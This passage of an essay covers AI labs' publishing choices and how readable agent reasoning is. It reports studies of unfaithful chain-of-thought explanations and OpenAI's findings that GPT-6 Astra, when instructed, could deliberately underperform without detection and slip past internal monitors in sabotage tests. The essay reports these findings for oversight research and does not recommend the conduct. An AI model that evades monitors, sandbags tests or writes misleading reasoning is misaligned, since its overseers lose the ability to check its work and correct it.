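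By 2025, Google DeepMind was delaying papers it considered strategic, while Anthropic, despite its earlier caution, published detailed advice on building agents and released Agent Skills as an open standard. Part of the dispute had also moved from publishing methods to disclosing results. Critics of proposals to make companies disclose more about their internal models argue that the results alone could speed up rivals by showing which research direction works and helping them raise money.

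The release of o1 gives some support to that argument. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained the model, yet DeepSeek and Moonshot both published reports on comparable reasoning models about four months later. They may have started before o1 appeared, and they could draw on years of open research, but secrecy still doesn't seem to have given OpenAI a long lead.

### Readable reasoning and GPT-6 Astra

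Several of the papers presented readable reasoning as an advantage. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought shows how a model may have reached its answer but doesn't fully explain the model's computation. The ReAct paper warned that an agent connected to the web could find private information or take harmful actions, and its developers limited their tests to Wikipedia and a simulated shop. The Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts papers acknowledged that more capable agents could be misused, but argued that written reflections and search steps made agents easier to understand. The Reflexion paper also suggested that people could monitor an agent's reflections before it used a tool.

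A model's readable explanation can still be false. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and wrote plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern. This was before o1, so reinforcement learning on long reasoning can't be the only cause of misleading chains of thought.

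OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. According to the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, monitorability is lower "across most output token lengths".

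Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its chain of thought, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A higher score is worse for oversight, because a model that can shape its visible reasoning can leave things out. Forkast attributes the less readable reasoning partly to "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more computation internally before it writes each token. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this explanation. If it is correct, some of the reasoning that earlier models had to write down now happens where nobody can read it, much as Habryka predicted in 2023.

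The results don't show that Astra behaves worse. OpenAI found no evidence that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and most of the failures came from tests in which researchers told it to evade the monitors. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But fewer flags are less reassuring when a model is better at avoiding them. OpenAI says its findings make it more important to develop checks that don't rely on the chain of thought.

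Astra therefore weakens the claim that planning methods make agents easier to oversee, but only for part of what agents produce. An agent still has to request a tool before it can run a command, and its plans, skills and messages to subagents are usually text. OpenAI monitors Astra's full trajectories, including its actions. The written thoughts between actions, which were ReAct's main contribution, have become less dependable. Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring such thoughts valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

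Parallel discovery also limits how much credit the papers deserve for agents with readable reasoning. If gamers and other researchers were already getting models to think in writing, publication brought forward both the benefits and the risks of such agents by a similar amount. In that case, Christiano's safety argument is strongest for choices companies would not otherwise have made, such as keeping an agent's reasoning readable when a less readable design performs better.
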